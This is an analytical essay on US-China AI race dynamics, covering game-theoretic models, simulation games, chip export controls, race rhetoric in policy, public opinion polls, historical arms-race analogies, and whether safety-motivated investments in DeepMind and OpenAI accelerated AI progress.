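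The argument requires both governments to take the dangers seriously, and each to believe that the other does. A government that thinks it can control superintelligence and avoid war may still see the race as a prisoner's dilemma. If American officials think there is a 45% chance that Chinese leaders see it this way, they can't put the chance of Chinese restraint above 55%, however much reassurance they receive. If they need at least a 50% chance to hold back themselves, a fairly small alarm could set off a race.

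Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. They lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because haste increases several catastrophic risks. For example, AI might find a rival's nuclear submarines, which would tempt each side to strike first. They also lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a small lead may not let a state dominate its rivals, who could steal its models or sabotage its data centres.

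They say that with those figures, racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But it is still never worse than restraint, and it is better if the rival races. So a state that took its rival's choice as given would still race if it had any doubt that the rival would hold back. Their case for restraint also depends on the claim that a state can influence its rival's choice.

Suppose the rival has a 70% chance of showing restraint if the state visibly does so, and a 30% chance if the state races. Restraint then has an expected value of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, and racing has one of 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6. Restraint is the better choice as long as it raises the rival's chance of restraint from 30% to more than about 53%. The reasoning is the same as in Jeffrey's example of deterrence.

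Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two reasons to expect such an influence. A state that races may convince its rival that the rival must also race to avoid domination, and that hoping for joint restraint is pointless, even if joint restraint was possible. A state that isn't racing can also try to stop its rival, for example by offering an agreement or threatening sabotage. They are more confident that racing changes what rivals think they would gain than what they would actually gain, and they don't estimate the size of either effect. Threats of sabotage also create a security dilemma, since a rival may hide its data centres and its opponent may then suspect the worst.

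In July 2025 they argued that no race to AGI was yet under way. Governments were spending fairly little on frontier AI, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many developers released their models openly. Their warning that racing could become a self-fulfilling prophecy applies best if there is still no race. They take no position on what a state should do if it is certain its rival will race regardless.

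### When danger restrains states, and when it doesn't

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a pause would serve a state's own interest. In their model, a leader and a laggard each choose to pause, which is safe, or to race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The result depends on the size of the lead, how much better it is to win than to lose, and how certain the states are about what it takes to build superintelligence. Most of all, it depends on how bad losing control would be compared with how good it would be to win safely. Four situations can arise:

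- both states pause, because they consider losing control extremely costly;
- both race, which is most likely when they are neck and neck;
- they either both pause or both race, depending on whether they trust each other;
- the leader pauses, but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

A public bet on racing can turn a pause into a race through beliefs alone only where the outcome depends on trust. Preparation can also start a race by changing the size of the lead. If a crash programme brought the lagging state level, both states could start racing even if neither changed its opinion of the other. Roussel and colleagues think there is currently little room for a stable pause, but that the room is growing as people take the danger more seriously. This depends on the danger each government perceives, so two governments could look at the same facts and disagree about which situation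 they are in.

Other models differ on whether a greater danger restrains anyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) describes a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, in which joint restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan argues that the report models states deciding whether to start a race, and that the size of the catastrophe stops mattering once a race has begun.

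For example, suppose there is a 30% chance of catastrophe whichever state deploys AGI first, and the second state gets nothing. A state that deploys first has a 70% chance of the prize, while a state that waits has none. The risk of catastrophe is the same either way, so making the catastrophe ten times worse wouldn't change the choice. It would only add to the cases in which states deploy AGI at an expected loss, which Tan calls the "suicide region".

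The argument depends on the rival deploying AGI anyway and on the winner taking nearly everything. If waiting gave even a modest chance that nobody would deploy an unsafe system, the catastrophe would no longer cancel out of the comparison between racing and waiting. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms also face a shared disaster, but they can still hold back because a leader that pauses reduces the danger, at least until its rival catches up.

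Tan's case is partly reassuring for someone deciding whether to prepare, because a rival that is already racing as fast as it can can't be provoked into racing. Preparing therefore doesn't change the scenario's likelihood by changing the rival's choice. Tan disagrees with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mostly about whether rivals can still change course.

These models also have only two players. Roussel and colleagues justify this by pointing out that very few countries have the necessary computing power and talent. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, and warns that the least cautious developer could decide the outcome for everyone. If seven rivals each had an independent 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all seven would is only 48%. A state that needed to be at least 50% sure that all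 of them would hold back would therefore race, even though it was 90% sure of each one.

### What rivals know about each other

A public programme also reveals its owner's strength to rivals. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found that such knowledge can make a race more dangerous. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

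Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who builds a safe AI, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| µ | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

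In every row, the danger is lowest when teams know nothing about capability. A team that knows its rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead, while a team that knows nothing has to choose a safety level that suits the average case. Lower enmity reduces the danger in most of these cases, and so does a larger µ, because cutting safety then adds less to a team's chance of winning. More knowledge is not always worse, as the last row shows. When enmity is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capability than only their own.

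*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies the result further. Rivals who discover they are close may cut corners, but those who discover they are far apart compete less. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) points out that a state that overestimates its rival may spend too much on capability and too little on safety. A government that exaggerates its progress to look strong could therefore make its rival more reckless, while an honest announcement of a very large lead might persuade the rival to give up.

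By contrast, Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder. The difference is largely due to timing. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose their level of safety once, so they can use what they know only to decide how much risk to take, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other. Openness is more likely to help if rivals have time to react to what they see.

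### How near the prize seems

A public bet on short timelines could encourage a race even if it doesn't mention rivals. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which players compete over many rounds for small rewards along the way and a large prize at the end. Players who skip precautions advance faster and avoid their cost, but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. Some players always take precautions, some never do, and some start safely and then copy their opponent's last move. Players imitate strategies that earn more, so those strategies spread through the population.

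In one example, the final prize is worth 10,000 and each round is worth 4. A prize 100 rounds away is worth 100 per round, so speed matters far more than the rewards along the way, but a prize a million rounds away is worth only 0.01 per round. With a 60% risk of a setback, unsafe players take over when the prize is near, and safe and conditional players take over when it is far away.

Han and colleagues also calculate how high the risk must be for players to play safe when the prize is near. If unsafe players move 1.5 times as fast, everyone would be better off playing safe once the risk exceeds 33%, but safe play spreads by itself only above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, players make each other worse off by racing, and regulation could help. Below 33%, in their model, speed benefits the players as a group, and safety rules would make them worse off.

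In this model, the distance to the prize is known, but real governments have to estimate it. Someone who publicly invests on the assumption that AGI is two years away may lead a rival to expect AGI sooner and become less willing to wait. This can happen without hostility on either side, but only if the rival takes the investment as evidence of how close AGI is. A government with its own forecasters and spies might learn little from it.

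### People in simulated races

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested similar incentives on people. Paired participants chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, while an unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

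The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players were no safer with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. When a player was level with their opponent and had just chosen safety, the odds that their next move would be unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made an unsafe move. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but the evidence for this was weaker.

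A planner would fear that if rivals saw a crash programme as an unsafe move, they would respond as the players did to such moves by an opponent. But the researchers found this pattern after their main predictions had failed, so it needs a new test. Each player also risked only their own winnings, whereas a disaster with superintelligence would affect both sides.

Simulation games can include diplomacy, espionage and war. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most sessions had 8 to 12 players, though some at conferences had up to 60. Four teams represented the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. A turn covered two years, in which each team chose up to two policy actions and divided its research effort,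 in secret if it wished. A facilitator then resolved all the moves at once, often with dice.

The companies almost always raced when research was public. They urged governments to take safety seriously while often neglecting it themselves. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Teams agreed to slow down or develop the most advanced AI jointly in only a few games, and cheating was common. Facilitators nearly always asked a team that was about to deploy such a system whether it wanted to delay for safety, and no team ever did. Games went better when states cooperated early, paused before the final stage or guaranteed each other's independence after one of them had won.

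Katzke and Futerman cite the attacks as evidence that a real race could lead to war. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, which makes the moves more plausible than those of complete novices. But the players were not heads of state, and most sessions took place in Europe or North America. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' moves, and wrote up the lessons with one other researcher. They completed record forms for only 17 of the games. They also deliberately made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, and gave teams victory conditions.

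Every game therefore began with rivals who already had reasons to compete, so nobody can tell from the results whether one side's preparation made the other race. Facilitators could test this by telling a random half of the Chinese teams at the start that the US had announced a crash programme, and then comparing how soon the two halves began cutting back on safety.

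## What race talk has changed in policy and public opinion

Over the past nine years, American officials and companies have left a long record of what they said about China, what the government then did, and how China responded. Comparing each step with what would probably have happened anyway gives some idea of how much talk of an AI race has mattered, though no controlled experiment can test this.

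### Early warnings and the chip controls

American fears of losing an AI race began in 2017, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim. That year, China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could make conflict more likely. They also thought the talk reflected real changes, because companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had openly announced its ambitions. Some rivalry would have followed even without talk of a race.

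Also in 2017, according to Transformer, OpenAI's Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about an "AGI Manhattan Project" in China and said his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. OpenAI eventually got $13 billion from Microsoft, which invested for commercial reasons, so OpenAI could grow without convincing the government that the Chinese project existed.

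In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, warned that the US was unprepared for China's progress. It recommended a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. But AI was improving quickly in those years, and the Pentagon would probably have increased its spending on AI even without the commission.

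The commission had a clearer effect on who joined the government. Transformer cites a WIRED report that traced the main work on chip controls to a few people who had overlapped at CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, and at the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had worked on the commission and had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford.

In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the analyst Paul Triolo says the policy took shape as concern in 2021 and 2022 about anyone misusing advanced AI turned into concern about China in particular, including the possibility that it would reach AGI first.

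Without that belief, the US government would probably still have imposed some controls. It had restricted sales to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei since 2019 and had ordinary military reasons to keep advanced chips from China's armed forces. But the controls might have been narrower, aimed at particular buyers instead of a whole country's ability to train large models.

China's response is easier to document. Werner's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (2024) lists restrictions on exports of gallium and germanium, two materials used in chips, and a $47.5 billion fund for the domestic chip industry. Werner sees a feedback loop in which each side's efforts convince the other that it must do more. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* similarly describes a "snowball effect", in which a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. However, the fund was China's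 third in a decade, and the first two came before the US export controls of 2022. The controls may have made the third fund larger or sped it up, but they don't explain why China wanted its own chip industry.

People also disagree about whether the controls have held China back. Phenomenal World (2025) judged them at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. In a debate covered by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund took the opposite view, quoting the head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who had said that the company's problem was never money but bans on advanced chips.

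Both could be right, because a ban can slow this year's training runs while giving more reason to build factories for the next decade. That would fit Ord's suggestion that the controls may have backfired by 2035. Smuggling reduces the immediate effect. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) values the restricted Nvidia chips now in Chinese hands at $10 billion, and reports that the US Commerce Department has issued a rule on remote access to American AI technology.

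### When AGI became the finish line

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, three ideas spread among American officials: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Together, these ideas make even a small lead seem worth almost any price. Each of them is necessary for that conclusion:

- If AGI is far off, China has time to build its own chips.
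- If AI improves gradually, the country in second place can catch up.
- If a lead doesn't let its holder dominate, coming second is a setback but not a disaster.

Officials who accepted all three had reason to put slowing China ahead of every other goal in AI policy. In January 2025, Axios reporters cited by Transformer found that every background conversation they had with Biden's senior team returned to the subject of China.

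Some of the influence came from people who were planning for this scenario. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks, funded CSET, RAND and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. It also published Levin's essay on leverage weighting and is Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. In 2024, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies stay ahead, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy lead would leave time for extra work on safety. People who hoped to make a race safer may have helped to start one if China wasn't racing to AGI when these efforts began.

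In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. Seven years earlier, Altman had said that China had such a project.

It is hard to name anything this recommendation changed. In October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung wrote in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that they did not yet see the secrecy or technology controls of the nuclear arms race in AI development. American companies still compete to build frontier AI, largely with private money. The recommendation could still have influenced officials in Beijing, who can't be sure which American proposals will become policy.

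### The same frame behind opposite policies

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office in January 2025. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, and David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said the model showed that Trump had been right to revoke it. Trump can hardly have been responding to R1, so Sacks was using the race to defend a decision Trump had already made.

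Several of Trump's advisers did not expect AGI soon, and Sacks said the US would win if the world ran on American technology. The administration's July 2025 Action Plan describes the US as "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", and the government's website *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* uses the same wording. But in December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China (Babic and Wong, 2026, *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*).

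Biden's officials wanted to win the race by keeping advanced chips from China. Sacks argued that letting Chinese AI run on American chips was better than giving China a reason to make its own, and he too presented this as a way to win. Since officials used the race frame to justify both policies, it can't explain the choice between them. Their beliefs about how soon AGI would arrive, and how decisive it would be, explain more.

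On regulation, the race frame has pushed more consistently toward deregulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that countries must give up safety rules to win. Abiri argues that the sacrifice fails even as a way to win, because leads disappear so quickly. By one measure, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

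Warnings about losing to China have a mixed record in US AI policy, although Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer that people in Washington can get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests, warned that it would let China take the lead. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his main stated objection was that it singled out the largest models whether or not people used them for anything risky. The next year, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws argued that the US would otherwise lose to China. The House of Representatives passed the ban, but it never became law.

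The best candidate for a case where race talk stopped a slowdown is from September 2026. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes how Amodei asked AI companies to accept outside scrutiny and slow down together. He warned that within six to twelve months, AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed the call, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated that they agreed. Trump refused, saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins."

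Trump gave other reasons too, calling the warnings a hoax and saying that robots would not take over the world. If he sees no danger, he has little reason to slow down even without a rival. But his administration has intervened when it saw a specific threat. In June 2026, it banned two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Trump also signed an order that month asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess new models before release. The order left the decision to the companies.

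Race talk did not prevent negotiations either. Within two weeks of rejecting the slowdown, Trump hosted China's president, Xi Jinping, and the two agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said the new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). According to the Chinese government, Xi said the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, *'Always under human control'*, 2026).

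The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, notes that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. Neither side has announced a limit on the pace of development. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, thinks the White House and its allies are now isolated in insisting that American AI must accelerate without government ground rules.

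### Whether China is racing

The case that race talk is dangerous depends heavily on what China would have done without it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, at least judging by its public statements and actions, but that it may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race becomes widely accepted.

China's published plans emphasize adopting AI more than building AGI. The government doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive statement of national AI strategy. It concentrates on spreading AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. On AGI, it says only that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" in the five-year plan of March 2026. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also describes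 a leadership preoccupied with adoption and state control.

Transformer reports that China's five-year plan includes no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state-led AGI project would need. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, writes that the plan centralises control over where data centres are built. The two claims are compatible, because a government can decide where companies put their data centres without combining the chips for one enormous training run. But control over location would make it easier to combine them later.

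Investment data supports the same conclusion, but less clearly. The Chinese developer Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, far less than Microsoft alone has put into OpenAI. But a company that can't buy enough advanced chips may spend little however ambitious it is. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) attributes Chinese developers' focus on other kinds of progress, such as efficiency and adoption, both to limits on the industry and to Beijing's priorities. If the limits matter more, China may be trying to race but unable to.

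People who believe that China is racing can also point to other evidence. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". The state has invested tens of billions of dollars in chips, and Chinese buyers have worked hard to get American ones. A government that wanted a decisive strategic advantage would also have good reason not to announce that aim in a five-year plan.

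An invented calculation shows how much the silence of the plans is worth as evidence. Suppose an analyst starts with a 40% belief that China is racing to AGI. The analyst thinks China's plans would leave out superintelligence with 90% probability if it isn't racing, and with 50% probability if it is racing but hiding the fact. After reading the plans, the analyst should believe that China is racing with a probability of:

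0.4 × 0.5 ÷ (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.2 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 27%

The plans are a reason to lower the estimated chance of a hidden race, but that chance remains substantial. Selling better American chips to Chinese companies could provide more evidence. If the companies used the extra chips mostly for giant training runs, a shortage of hardware had probably been holding them back, but if they used them mostly to serve customers, they had probably chosen to focus on adoption.

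Chinese opinion isn't uniform either. *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game'* (Zhou, 2026) reports a Chinese academic's warning that the country must not lose and must overhaul how it innovates. The race frame therefore has supporters in China, though this one presumably thinks the country isn't yet competing hard enough. In November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. The article didn't call for slowing down, and leaders who take its warning seriously might want to hold back or to develop such AI first.

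There is much less evidence of how China has reacted to American talk than of how it has reacted to American policy. The fund and the mineral restrictions followed the chip controls, and China might have responded the same way if the US had imposed the controls without mentioning a race. The most direct evidence about talk is an anecdote. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration released its Action Plan. A Chinese participant said that the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. If such setbacks are common, race talk makes a race more likely by weakening those who oppose one, and this effect might not show up in budgets for years.

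### What race messages do to public opinion

Race talk could also work through voters. In an experiment published in 2019, GovAI, a research organisation then based at Oxford University, tested this on Americans. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports the results. The researchers first told every participant that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning between the US and China. They then gave some participants one of three short news articles:

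- a nationalist one, in which a senior security official said the US should invest heavily to stay ahead of China;
- a warning, with a quotation from Elon Musk, that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war;
- a similar warning with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Participants said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the US should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the US should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some of its advantages.

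Only the second article had a clear effect. It cut agreement with military investment by 27%. The nationalist article did little.

This doesn't show that race talk is harmless, because every participant had already read that a race was beginning. The researchers measured only the added effect of a nationalist message, which may be small because the opening sentence had already influenced participants' views.

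The effect of the warning is also uncertain. Three articles and two statements gave six comparisons. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about 26%. Hawking's article gave the same warning of war but had no clear effect, which is odd. The participants may have trusted one speaker more, or the difference may be chance. The result is modestly encouraging for anyone who wants to reduce public support for an arms race, but they should test the message again before spending much on it.

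Later polls seem to disagree about how much Americans care about winning.

| Poll | What people had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | How important it is for the US to lead in AI, from 0 to 10 | 72% chose 6 or more, and 37% chose 10 |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | How important it is for the US to lead in developing AI | 43% said extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |
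| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter AI rules, even if the US might lose its lead to China | A majority preferred stricter rules |

The first two figures differ mostly because the pollsters counted different answers. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) counts everyone above the middle of the scale. The 43% in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) counts only the strongest answers. Adding Pew's "somewhat" group brings the total to 77%, close to RAND's 72%.

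The Change Research poll differs because it made people choose between safety and leadership, while RAND and Pew asked whether leadership matters without mentioning possible trade-offs. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, even when the question mentioned losing the lead. In an earlier Change Research survey, from March 2025, majorities supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's progress, but majorities also preferred stricter rules at home, even if these made American companies less competitive. Many people evidently want both safety and leadership, and put safety first when they have to choose.

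The GovAI results fit this pattern. Answers to the survey's two statements were almost unrelated (correlation −0.05), so people who favoured cooperation with China were hardly less likely than others to favour more military investment. A politician can quote only the RAND poll to say that the public wants to win the race, or only the Change Research poll to say that largely the same voters want regulation.

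None of these polls shows that race talk created the public's concern about China. RAND found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about Chinese leadership, which suggests that the worry comes from broader views of China. Public opinion has had limited influence on policy so far. Most voters prefer stricter rules, but Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law.

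### The German bomb and the missile gap

In June 2026, 36% of Americans told Pew Research Center that China was ahead in developing AI, while 12% said the US was. The US government has twice before built powerful weapons partly because it overestimated a rival.

Fear of a German atomic bomb led physicists to warn President Roosevelt in 1939, and the US began the Manhattan Project in 1942. That year, the German army decided that a bomb couldn't be ready in time to affect the war, and the German programme stayed small. Allied investigators learned this in late 1944, but the American project didn't slow down. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left because Germany had no bomb. Within weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, Stalin ordered an all-out Soviet programme.

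Fear of a German bomb affected when the first atomic bomb was built and who built it. It probably didn't determine whether anyone would ever build one, because physicists in several countries had known about nuclear fission since early 1939. The fear also led the US into a race with the Soviet Union, which began in earnest after it had become clear that there had been no race with Germany.

The missile gap was based on an overestimate of the number of Soviet missiles. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American analysts predicted that it would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on closing the gap. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers. The US still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade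 catching up, though the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had given it another reason to do so.

Correcting the mistake did not stop the build-up in either case, because by then other people had reasons to continue it. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), the historian Lawrence Freedman argues that domestic pressures can drive such competitions as much as real geopolitical need. If a government expands its AI programme because it thinks China is racing, better intelligence about China may come too late to change the government's course.

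China's AI abilities are easier to check than the Soviet missile count was, because many Chinese companies publish their models and anyone can test them. Only spy planes and satellites could count Soviet missiles. But testing a model shows what China can do now, not whether its leaders intend to race.

### Profit and ordinary rivalry

A sceptic can accept this history and still doubt that race talk made much difference. Companies would compete to build the best AI even if China didn't exist, because the winner stands to make a lot of money. States have always wanted better weapons than their rivals have. Verity Harding, who directs the project behind the Bennett School's essays, thinks that competition between nations over AI is inevitable, but that calling it an arms race makes things worse.

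Transformer's own evidence partly supports the sceptic. When senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about a privacy scandal in 2018, he warned them about Chinese competitors. In 2025, OpenAI cited China to support every item on its policy wish list, from data centres to looser copyright rules. Companies that cite China to get things they already wanted would probably have lobbied for them anyway. But a different argument might have worked less well, in which case the effect of race talk is how much more often the lobbying succeeded.

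The explanations are easiest to tell apart when governments or companies act against commercial interests. The chip controls cost Nvidia sales, and the company called them misguided, so its commercial interests can't explain why Biden imposed them. Fear of China can, but that includes ordinary military rivalry as well as belief in a race to AGI. In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies asked to slow down, and Trump cited the race when he refused. But slowing down might also have been profitable. David Sacks accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hold back newer rivals, and said AI companies faced huge liabilities if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

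A planner would need to estimate how much belief in a race to AGI raised the chance of the chip controls, and how much the controls raise the chance that China races. In this invented example, the controls had a 70% chance of happening without the belief and a 90% chance with it, and they make China 10 percentage points more likely to race. The belief then adds 0.2 × 10, or 2 points, to the chance of a race, which is more than the 1.6-point break-even shift for the crash programme in the earlier example. If ordinary rivalry alone would have given the controls an 85% chance, the belief adds only half a point.

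It isn't even clear whether the controls make a race more or less likely, because they may make China more eager to race but less able to. If they lowered the chance of a serious Chinese challenge by 10 percentage points instead of raising it, belief in the race would have made a race less likely, as many of the officials who wrote the controls hoped.

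## Estimating whether safety-motivated bets sped up AI

Some people who worried about advanced AI tried to make it safer by backing companies that were building it or founding new ones. If those bets sped up progress, they shifted probability from later arrival dates to earlier ones. People disagree about which date would be best, so the shift isn't necessarily bad, but a planner has to know its size before judging its value. As with race talk, the size depends on what would have happened without the bets.

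### Four steps

A planner can make the estimate in four steps, each with its own weak point:

1. Name what the bet supplied, such as money, people, ideas, publicity or products. People are easy to overcount, because a researcher who joins one AI company has often left another.
2. Estimate how much of it would have come anyway, and how soon. This is the weakest step of all. Nobody can observe the history without the bet, and those who know most about it often have a reputation or a shareholding to protect.
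3. Convert the remainder into months of progress. Nobody has measured how much faster AI research goes for each extra dollar, so a reasonable change in one assumption can double or halve the answer.
4. Add the reactions of competitors. It is easy to count the same investment twice here, or to forget reactions that slow progress, such as new regulation.

For money or computing power, a rough conversion is:

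months gained = duration × returns × proportional increase in resources

"Returns" is the percentage by which progress speeds up when resources rise by 1%. Gan's model of takeoff, in which progress depends on the square root of research compute, implies returns of about 0.5. A bet that added 4% to the whole field's resources for a year would then move AI progress ahead by 12 × 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.24 months, or about a week.

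Products and discoveries need a different formula:

months gained = months the event came early × pass-through

Pass-through is the share of the head start that lasts until the milestone. It is 1 if everything that follows happens in the same order and at the same pace. It is lower if later work has to wait for something else, such as new chip factories. It is above 1 only if the early event speeds up later progress, for example by bringing in a competitor that would have stayed out.

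### DeepMind's first investor

In 2010, Demis Hassabis was trying to raise money for DeepMind, a new London company that aimed to build AGI. He met the investor Peter Thiel at an annual AI conference that Thiel funded. According to LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people, the host was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who believed in the power of AI but worried that it could destroy people. Thiel's Founders Fund then paid $2.3 million for nearly half of DeepMind, according to Blockworks. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds AI safety work, invested in later rounds and ended up owning about 1%.

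The money would have been hard to replace. Tremendous' *Why Almost Every Investor Passed on DeepMind* (2026) quotes Hassabis recalling that finding the first funding was "very hard". A prominent AI researcher told him his idea was "just nonsense". The introduction may have been easier to replace, since Hassabis was determined enough that he might have reached Thiel without the conference. Business Insider reports that he spent a year preparing for the meeting and planned to talk about chess because he knew Thiel loved it.

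If DeepMind would have started a year later without the introduction, the field would still have lost much less than a year, because the boom in neural networks took off after a University of Toronto team won an image-recognition contest in 2012, without DeepMind's involvement. If a tenth of DeepMind's head start carried over to AGI, the introduction sped up AGI by about five weeks. Competitors' reactions could have had a much larger effect. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, which worried the people who founded OpenAI the following year.

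### OpenAI and the $30 million grant

In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The email became public in their later lawsuit. That December, they and others launched OpenAI as a nonprofit. Even if somebody was bound to build AGI eventually, a new competitor could bring the date forward by years.

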